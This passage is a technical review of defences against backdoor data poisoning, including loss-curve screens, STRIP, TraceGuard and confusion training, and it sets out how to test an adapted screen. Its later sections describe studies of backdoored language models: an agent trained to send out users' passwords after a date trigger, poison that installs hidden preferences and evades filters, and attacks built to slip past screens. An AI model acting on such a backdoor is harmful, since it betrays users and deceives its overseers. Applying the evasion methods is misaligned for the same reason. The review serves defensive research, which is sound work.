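| Spoken digits (AudioMNIST) | AudioNet, convolutional | About 250 (1%) | 27–50 | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Convolutional | About 750 (3%) | 36–50 | 99.42% | 0.17% |
| Types of question (TREC) | Two-layer LSTM | About 55 (1%) | 75–100 | 95.44% | 0.38% |
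| Age from a photograph | ResNeXt50, convolutional | About 41 (1%) | 47–80 | 100% | 0.04% |

These are good results for a method that nobody tuned to sound or text. Some of the samples are small, however, and the method could find all 41 poisoned faces even if its true detection rate were about 93%. According to the paper's abstract, the detection rate is at least 95.52% and the false positive rate is at most 0.61% in every test. But the detection rates for spoken digits and TREC are slightly below 95.52%, and the false positive rates in several image tests are above 0.61%.

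Gao and colleagues did not retrain a model on the filtered data, so nobody knows how well the backdoors would have survived. They did examine the poisoned images that Telltale missed in two attacks. For WaNet, which slightly warps the whole picture, Telltale missed 67 of 2,500 poisoned images, and the backdoored network did not give the attacker's label to 40 of those. The other 27 would probably be too few to implant the backdoor, since the attack worked poorly even with 500.

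The network misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale flagged in these two tests. The screen may therefore remove more clean data from a pool with many unusual or wrongly labelled samples.

### How general is it?

The tests were narrower than the list of data types suggests. The sounds and texts were short, and the networks processing them were small. In every test outside image classification, the attacker used false labels. The age test had a numerical output, but its inputs were still photographs, with a white square as the trigger. The attacker's target was always an age of 50, which a network can learn much as it would learn a class. A forecasting backdoor, by contrast, has to produce a series of values that may depend on the preceding readings.

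Gao and colleagues did not try Telltale on graphs, tables, program code or forecasts. Telltale was also not among the 13 defences that Nguyen and colleagues adapted to forecasting. Each of these data types would require some changes:

- In a graph, Telltale could look only for the victims, because the attacker's added nodes usually have no labels.
- Decision trees don't learn in repeated passes. With gradient boosting, a defender could record each row's loss after each new tree, but nobody seems to have tested this.
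- A model that writes text or code has a loss for every word it should produce. If the attacker controls one word in twenty, the average over all twenty will mostly reflect the others, so the defender should keep a separate curve for each word or short stretch.
- Large language models may see most of their training text only once or a few times, which leaves no converged stretch to examine. A curator could train a smaller model for many passes, as long as it learns the same backdoor.

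The last point also affects the amount of computation needed. Gao and colleagues trained for 30 to 400 passes, and the longest run was for Narcissus, with an update after every four images.

### Against ASSET and confusion training

Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with ASSET and confusion training on CIFAR-10. Unlike Telltale, the other two screens had trusted clean images to work with. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate.

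| Pool | ASSET | Confusion training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, 0.05% poison | 90.72%, 1.46% | 12.00%, 8.31% | 96.00%, 0.61% |
| Backdoor for one source class, 2% | 73.38%, 37.52% | 96.80%, 2.35% | 97.55%, 0.45% |
| Adaptive attack, 0.3% | 65.34%, 24.61% | 93.45%, 4.90% | 95.33%, 1.97% |
| No poison | 37.02% of clean images flagged | 6.59% | 1.24% |

In a clean pool of 50,000 images, ASSET would discard about 18,500, confusion training 3,300 and Telltale 620. This clean-pool result probably matters most to a curator, because most pools contain no poison. ASSET discards so many perhaps because it always selects the most suspicious samples in each batch and pushes them away from the rest, even when every sample is clean.

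ASSET's figures are hard to reconcile. The Narcissus pool contained only 25 poisoned images, so it was almost identical to the clean pool, yet ASSET flagged 1.46% of clean images in one and 37% in the other. The training settings may have differed, or ASSET's threshold may be unstable. Either way, these results don't establish 37% as the normal rate.

Confusion training failed against Narcissus, as Pan and colleagues predicted for triggers that resemble real features of the target class. But confusion training's false positive rate on clean data may be lower than the table suggests. Qi and colleagues measured 2.2% with 2,000 trusted images and 12.5% with 250. Gao and colleagues overlooked that test and did not state how many trusted images they used, so a smaller trusted set might explain their rate of 6.59%.

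Unlike Telltale, confusion training has been tested on EMBER, the table of Windows programs, and Qi and colleagues present the result as evidence that the method works beyond images. It still needs discrete labels and a suitable network. On CIFAR-10 it was reliable with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which are harder to train. Someone adapting it to a recurrent or graph network would have to check whether that network trains easily enough.

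### The adaptive attack

The adaptive attack in the table gives poisoned and clean images similar representations in the network, partly by adding the trigger to some images while keeping their correct labels. This defeats spectral signatures and activation clustering. The attack was not designed to evade Telltale, which uses only the loss. Even so, Telltale's false positive rate rose to 1.97%, so it would have removed about 980 clean images to catch 143 of the 150 poisoned ones.

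A proper test would let the attacker train a stand-in network, run Telltale on candidate poison and keep the samples that pass. SafeTime, the screen for forecasting data, has been tested this way, but Telltale has not, so its resistance to an informed attacker is unknown.

### Early loss and late loss

Telltale could still work where ABL fails, because it discards the losses from early training. The two earlier findings that seem to count against any loss-based screen both concern that period. In forecasting, the loss on poisoned windows soon converged to the clean level. On graphs, Lin and colleagues found that loss often separated poisoned from clean data poorly, but they plotted only the first 10 passes.

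Poisoned and clean samples may have different losses late in training because the poisoned samples share a trigger. Once training has converged, a clean sample's loss depends on its own details and moves up and down as the network adjusts to other samples. Every update that strengthens the network's response to the trigger affects all the poisoned samples, so their losses may be steadier or move together. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues found that the loss curves of poisoned and clean images differed more clearly after convergence than before it.

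Forecasting might weaken this pattern. If poisoned and clean windows have the same average loss, only the fluctuations can distinguish them. A forecaster never predicts noisy readings exactly, so much of a poisoned window's loss will come from ordinary noise. Neighbouring windows also share most of its readings, so their loss curves should be similar to its own. If Telltale scores whole windows, signal dilution is also a problem, but it can't explain why the early losses converged, because Nguyen and colleagues plotted the loss for the poisoned channels only.

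Some graph networks process the whole graph in every update, so their losses may show little fluctuation to measure late in training.

An experiment on the PEMS03 traffic data could settle the question for forecasting. Researchers would poison the data with BackTime, train for about 100 passes and record the loss for each channel in each window. They would then run the remaining steps of Telltale twice, once on the first 10 passes and once on the passes after convergence, and compare detection rates at the same false positive rate. They should also train on an unpoisoned copy and check the loss curves for the same channels and moments, in case these were already unusual before the attack.

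If only the late curves exposed the poison, the earlier failures would be little evidence of how well Telltale works. If neither the early nor the late curves exposed it, loss would be a poor basis for screening forecasts at any stage. For graphs, PROTEINS_full would be a good dataset for this test, because isolating graphs by early loss did no better there than picking them at random.

Specialised screens would still be needed even after a positive result, because loss reduces each sample to one number per training pass and discards the structure that other screens use. On the AIDS molecules, for instance, ABL's isolation step found 34% of the poisoned graphs, while MADE, which also uses the similarity of linked atoms, found 82%. However, attackers have learned to imitate such structure, so loss curves are still useful as a different kind of evidence.

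### STRIP with a new disturbance for each data type

Yansong Gao, Telltale's lead author, had tried a different approach to a general defence in 2019. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* extends STRIP, a run-time check that Gao and colleagues had built for images, to text and sound. The extended version still flags an input if the predictions barely change across 100 disturbed copies, but how the copies are disturbed depends on the type of data.

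For images, the defender blends in other pictures, which can come from an unrelated collection. For sound, the defender adds another recording. Blending doesn't work for text, so the defender replaces a random 70% of the words with distinctive words from another text.

With thresholds that rejected 3% of clean inputs, the method missed no triggered images in the main tests. When the classifier was an LSTM, it missed 2.05% of triggered film reviews and 3.5% of triggered consumer complaints. With a convolutional network, it missed 0.15% of the complaints. For spoken digits, it missed about 5%, including some recordings whose triggers had not worked. When the threshold was changed to reject only 1% of clean complaints, the method missed 19.6% of the triggered ones with the LSTM.

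On film reviews, the method's results depended heavily on where the replacement words came from. The reviews fall into only two classes, and words from a review of the same class may leave the prediction unchanged. The method missed 10.3% of triggered reviews when the replacement words came from either class, five times as many as when they came only from the class the model had not predicted.

The length of the trigger also affects detection. The attacker scattered seven trigger words through each review, and on average about two survived the replacement. At least one survived in 92% of the copies, which was evidently enough to keep the predictions stable. A single-word trigger would survive in only 30% of the copies, so a defender might have to replace fewer words to detect it.

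Later work has shown the limits of this approach. For speech, Wang and colleagues added a second kind of disturbance to expose triggers that blending missed. They aim for a detector that works across speech tasks and networks, a narrower goal than covering all data types. Forecasting was even harder. When Nguyen and colleagues adapted STRIP to the Weather data, its AUROC against a fixed random trigger was 0.30, so it usually ranked clean windows as more suspicious than triggered ones. On PEMS03, checking 200 windows took 278 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the forecasts alone.

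### Images and text together

Newer methods that cover several data types mostly deal with images and text. *TraceGuard* screens collections of captioned images before training. It gives each image-caption pair six scores, based on its neighbours among the images and texts, text that recurs across the collection, and what changes when the defender deletes part of the caption. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the set-ups, the attack measure was at most 1% after training on the remaining data.

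Unlike Telltale, *TraceGuard* does not need to train the model the attacker is targeting. But some adaptive attacks evaded it, and it removed data unnecessarily from clean collections. Its scores also require captions, so it would need new features to screen tables or sensor readings.

*Beyond Static Cues* (2026) calls its method "modality-agnostic", meaning that the trigger can be in an image, in text or in both. The method checks a multimodal language model at run time, as the model starts to write an answer. It tracks how the model's attention moves between image and text and how the scores of possible next words change, then compares both with harmless reference inputs. Against attacks with triggers in both the image and the text, it reduced the average attack success rate to 5.2%, compared with 71.8% and 81.3% for two other defences. The method could not be used on a traffic forecaster,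 which has no image and text to compare, or on a decision tree, which has no attention.

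## Testing an adapted screen before relying on it

Anyone who adapts a screen has to test it on their own kind of data. The test requires training the model many times, in this order:

1. Run the screen on a pool believed to be clean.
2. Plant known poison of several kinds in copies of that pool, at several rates.
3. Screen each copy, retrain and measure the attack success rate.
4. Measure how much accuracy the screening costs, including on rare groups.
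5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with poison designed to pass the screen.

### A pool believed clean

The first run uses poison-free data to measure how much good data the screen discards. On poison-free collections of captioned images, *TraceGuard* removed 5% to 10% of the data when it all came from one source and 20% when it came from several. The test pool should therefore have the same mixture of sources as the real one. Data that the owner gathered before outsiders could contribute is a good choice for this pool. Most of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed do not discuss what happens without an attack, and many of the defences they ran lowered accuracy even when there was none.

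Trusted clean data also lets a defender set the threshold for flagging samples without guessing the poisoning rate. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to each sample and flags those whose predictions barely change, using the scores of trusted samples to set the threshold. Suppose a defender has 999 trusted samples and flags anything more suspicious than the tenth most suspicious of them. A new clean sample is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

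The same calculation works for any score, as long as the trusted samples resemble the clean part of the pool and go through the same steps. If the network trained on the pool but not on the trusted samples, it may have memorised the pool, and the two sets of scores will not be comparable.

### Planting poison that works

The planted attacks should differ in ways that could affect whether the screen detects them. Some should use false labels and others correct ones, and the trigger should sometimes cover a small part of an item and sometimes all of it. The test should include easy attacks as well as difficult ones, because a screen can fail on an easy one. In the tests by Abad and colleagues, a simple patch still worked 93.8% of the time against one of the defences.

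The defender should first train a model on each poisoned copy without screening it. If the attack fails anyway, its failure after screening is not evidence that the screen works. One of the 19 attacks in the *TraceGuard* tests had a success rate of only 0.02% before any defence.

An adapted screen should be tested separately at low poisoning rates. Against one attack at a 20% poisoning rate, *TraceGuard* cut the attack's success rate to 4%, but it missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5%. Class sizes in the test data should also match those in the real pool. In Lin and colleagues' *RPP* experiments on handwritten digits, activation clustering caught 61.8% of the poison when the biggest class was twice as large as the small ones, 31.5% when it was 100 times as large and 0.1% when it was 200 times as large.

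### Retraining, with two comparisons

After screening and retraining, the defender should compare the result with two other models, one trained after removing the same number of items at random and the other after removing exactly the planted poison. In the *TraceGuard* tests, one attack succeeded 88.7% of the time with no removal, 88.8% with random removal, 4.2% with *TraceGuard* and 5.6% with all the poison removed by hand. The screen therefore did about as well as any screen could, and training on less data did not cause the drop. If an attack still works after the defender removes every poisoned item, the trigger probably fools clean models too, as some graph and table triggers did.

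Retraining a model on the screened data is needed to check whether the backdoor still works, and neither the detection rate nor the purity of the remaining data can replace it. *TraceGuard* caught 91% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, yet the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of the same attack, the few poisoned samples that the screen missed were enough to keep the backdoor working. The success rate was 79% after removing only the detected poison and 1.6% after removing all of it.

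One training run per setting is too few. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a model that acts as a software agent. In one setting, they trained it four times, changing only the random seed. The final training losses were within 0.007 of one another, but the attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A defender who had seen only the 23% run might have credited the screen for a low rate that was due to the seed.

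### Accuracy on rare groups

Overall accuracy can hide most of the damage a screen does. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men are rare. They used EPIc, a defence that repeatedly drops training samples whose effect on the model is unlike that of others. It stopped the backdoor almost completely, and overall accuracy was 94.0%. But accuracy on the worst-performing group was only 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when they prevented EPIc from removing samples from the rare group. Rare and poisoned samples both look like outliers, and EPIc removed them at similar rates.

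An owner might try to repair this by giving more weight to samples that are hard for the model, but that can restore the backdoor. Just Train Twice, a method of this kind, repeats the samples that a first model gets wrong. On the same photographs, the attack worked 97.7% of the time with the unmodified method and 0.3% of the time when the researchers prevented the method from repeating poisoned samples.

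Before the test, the defender should list the groups that matter, such as speakers with a certain accent or sensors on quiet roads, and then count how many examples the screen removes from each. Results for small groups are noisy. For example, with 100 test items and a true accuracy of 50%, the measured accuracy has a typical error of 5 percentage points.

### An attacker who knows the screen

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) shows why the last step is necessary. Its three new attacks, designed around common outlier filters, evaded them when none of the existing attacks it tested could. Even so, only about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed were tested against an adaptive attacker.

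The tester can play the attacker by generating many versions of the poison, running the screen on them and training a model on those that pass. The tester then compares how well the attack works with and without the screen. When an attacker altered both images and captions to evade *TraceGuard*, its detection rate against one attack fell to 1%, but the attack's success rate before any defence also fell, from 87.4% to 8.1%. Against another attack, detection fell to 12.7% and the success rate after screening rose from 1.6% to 16.5%, which shows a real but limited weakness in the screen.

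Screens that rely on poison being easy to learn need this test too. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes an attacker who deliberately makes the network learn the poison more slowly. The resulting backdoor worked on 99.99% of triggered images, apparently with no defence in place, so slower learning does not necessarily weaken an attack.

### The arithmetic of rare poison

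Suppose a pool of 100,000 items contains 100 poisoned ones, and a screen has passed its tests with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It removes 95 poisoned items and 999 clean ones (1% of 99,900), so only 8.7% of the 1,094 removed items are poisoned. Five poisoned items remain among the 98,906 items left in the pool.

In general, if ε is the poisoning rate, r the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the poisoned share of the removed items is

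εr / (εr + (1 − ε)f).

Improving r from 95% to 100% would raise this share only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting f to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. With the original screen but 10 poisoned items instead of 100, the share would be below 1%.

The number of flagged items is also poor evidence of an attack. This screen would flag 1,000 items in a clean pool and 1,094 in the poisoned one. A rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because a new contributor uses a different microphone, would increase the count about as much. The false positive rates of published screens on clean photographs differ by far more than that.

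### Do the last five matter?

A remainder of 0.005% may still be enough to poison a language model, because the number of poisoned samples can matter more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest experiment on the question when it was published in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

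Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained finished models further on instructions. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed. They also found that later training on clean text slowly weakened one kind of backdoor, but they did not test whether such backdoors survive the full training of a commercial model. Anthropic limits the claim about the 250 documents to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

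In later studies, the number of poisoned examples needed to create a backdoor differed with the behaviour being taught. Pallakonda and colleagues taught an agent to send out a user's passwords once the date reached a certain year. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never appeared with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these were 49% of the data, and it was common with about 1,000 or more. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a small add-on that adjusts an existing language model. With 19 poisoned examples, or 3.5% of the training set, the attack worked about half the time.

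Five poisoned items would have been too few for the attack to succeed in any of these experiments, but they could be enough elsewhere. One mislabelled copy of a table row, for example, can reverse a random forest's prediction for that row. The defender can find out how many are enough by adding 5, 10, 20 and 50 poisoned items to separate unscreened copies of the pool and training a model on each. A separate run should test the items that the screen missed, because they may be stronger or weaker than a random selection.

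When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, the screen's detection rate determines how many the attacker must submit. If the attack needs 250 and the screen catches 95%, the attacker must submit 5,000, or 20 times as many. That increase helps the defender a lot if each document costs money or needs a separate account, but very little if a program can publish them by the thousand.

### False success

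A defence can lower the attack success rate by ruining the model. In tests by Abad and colleagues on CIFAR-100, the AIBD defence kept attack success at or below 0.1% at poisoning rates of up to 1%. But the model's accuracy on ordinary images was about 3%, so it recognised hardly anything, with or without a trigger. In the *TraceGuard* tests, two defences each reduced one attack's success rate by about 96 percentage points, but one lost 92 points of ordinary performance and the other only 1. Combined ratings such as FDER only partly solve this problem, so evaluations should report attack success and ordinary performance separately.

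The other common error is to set the threshold with information that a real defender lacks. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) points out that spectral signatures and SPECTRE require a limit on the poisoning rate, which users seldom know. A tester makes this error by planting 1% poison and then setting the screen's expected poisoning rate to 1%. It is fairer to run the screen with guesses several times too low and several times too high. A wrong guess can make the defence fail. In the *TraceGuard* test at a 20% poisoning rate, a rule that always removed 5% of the data left the attack working 97.6% of the time.

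The same applies to the number of clusters, the network layer and every other setting. The defender can choose these settings using some of the planted attacks, then keep them unchanged and measure the results on attacks of a different kind.

### Poison that filters could not find

Some poisoned data may contain nothing that a filter can recognise. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied the questions and answers used to train language models to follow instructions. A model instructed to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, wrote short, ordinary answers, and the researchers deleted every answer that seemed to refer to that subject. Models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it. In a second version, the models favoured it mainly when a question contained a trigger.

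The attack survived eleven defences that work on the data. In one, a language model was given an exact description of the attack and searched for affected answers, but it removed at most 5.8% of them. Simpler filters flagged between 4% and 8% of clean data, so the language model's removals were probably close to random. In another defence, a model paraphrased every answer, which weakened some versions of the attack. One model named Ronald Reagan as its favourite 24% of the time instead of 78%, but for the United Kingdom the figure rose from 36% to 52%.

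The eleven defences are not equally strong evidence. One was a control that removed 10% of the data at random. Four others, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, used representations from a general sentence model that had not been trained on the poisoned data. The main datasets also contained only poisoned answers, so there was no poisoned minority for a screen to detect. The results for the informed judge and paraphrasing are stronger evidence, because neither defence depends on a clean majority.

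The result concerns instruction text and may not extend far beyond it. Answers to open-ended questions carried the preference much better than answers to narrower ones, which suggests that a table cell or a sensor reading would be harder for an attacker to use this way. The attack also depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. Limiting how much of the pool any one source can supply might therefore weaken the attack.

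Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where data came from with audits of whole datasets and of the trained model, including methods that examine its internal workings.

### When a screen fails its test

The safest fallback is to train only on data from trusted sources, if there is enough of it. A smaller trusted set can be used for a different screen, such as ASSET or confusion training. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues warn that a typical set of 10 to 1,000 samples will contain too few members of rare groups, so the screen may treat other members of those groups as poison. Whoever assembles the trusted set should deliberately include rare groups.

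If the tests show that false labels are the main weakness, another option is to relabel the data using a source the attacker could not reach.

A screen that is too weak to classify single items reliably can still help find a malicious contributor if the owner records who supplied each item. Suppose 1,000 contributors supply 100 items each, and one of them poisons all 100. A screen that detects only 20% of poisoned items and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag about 20 of that contributor's items and about one from each of the others. If the screen's errors are independent, an honest contributor has less than one chance in ten million of reaching ten flags. The owner can then set aside everything from the suspicious account, including the roughly 80 poisoned items that the screen missed. An attacker can respond by using many accounts. An honest person with an unusual accent may also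 collect many flags, so someone should look at the data before excluding anyone.

The trained model can provide further evidence, though ordinary tests are little help. The larger of Pallakonda and colleagues' two poisoned agents scored about as well as the original model on 18 standard benchmarks. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) shows that a defender with full access to the model can often reconstruct a simple text trigger. This worked when the trigger was a moderate number of phrases that all had to appear, but most attempts with ten phrases fell short even with 10,000 examples. Direct questioning exposed Draganov and colleagues' simpler attack every time, but it also flagged a clean model as suspicious 30% of the time and did much worse when the preference had a trigger.

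If the doubt remains, the owner can restrict what the model can do. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before an agent runs it. It blocked every attempt to send out passwords, but also 1.73% of legitimate commands. All the attempts used the same malicious command, so the monitor's performance against others is unknown.
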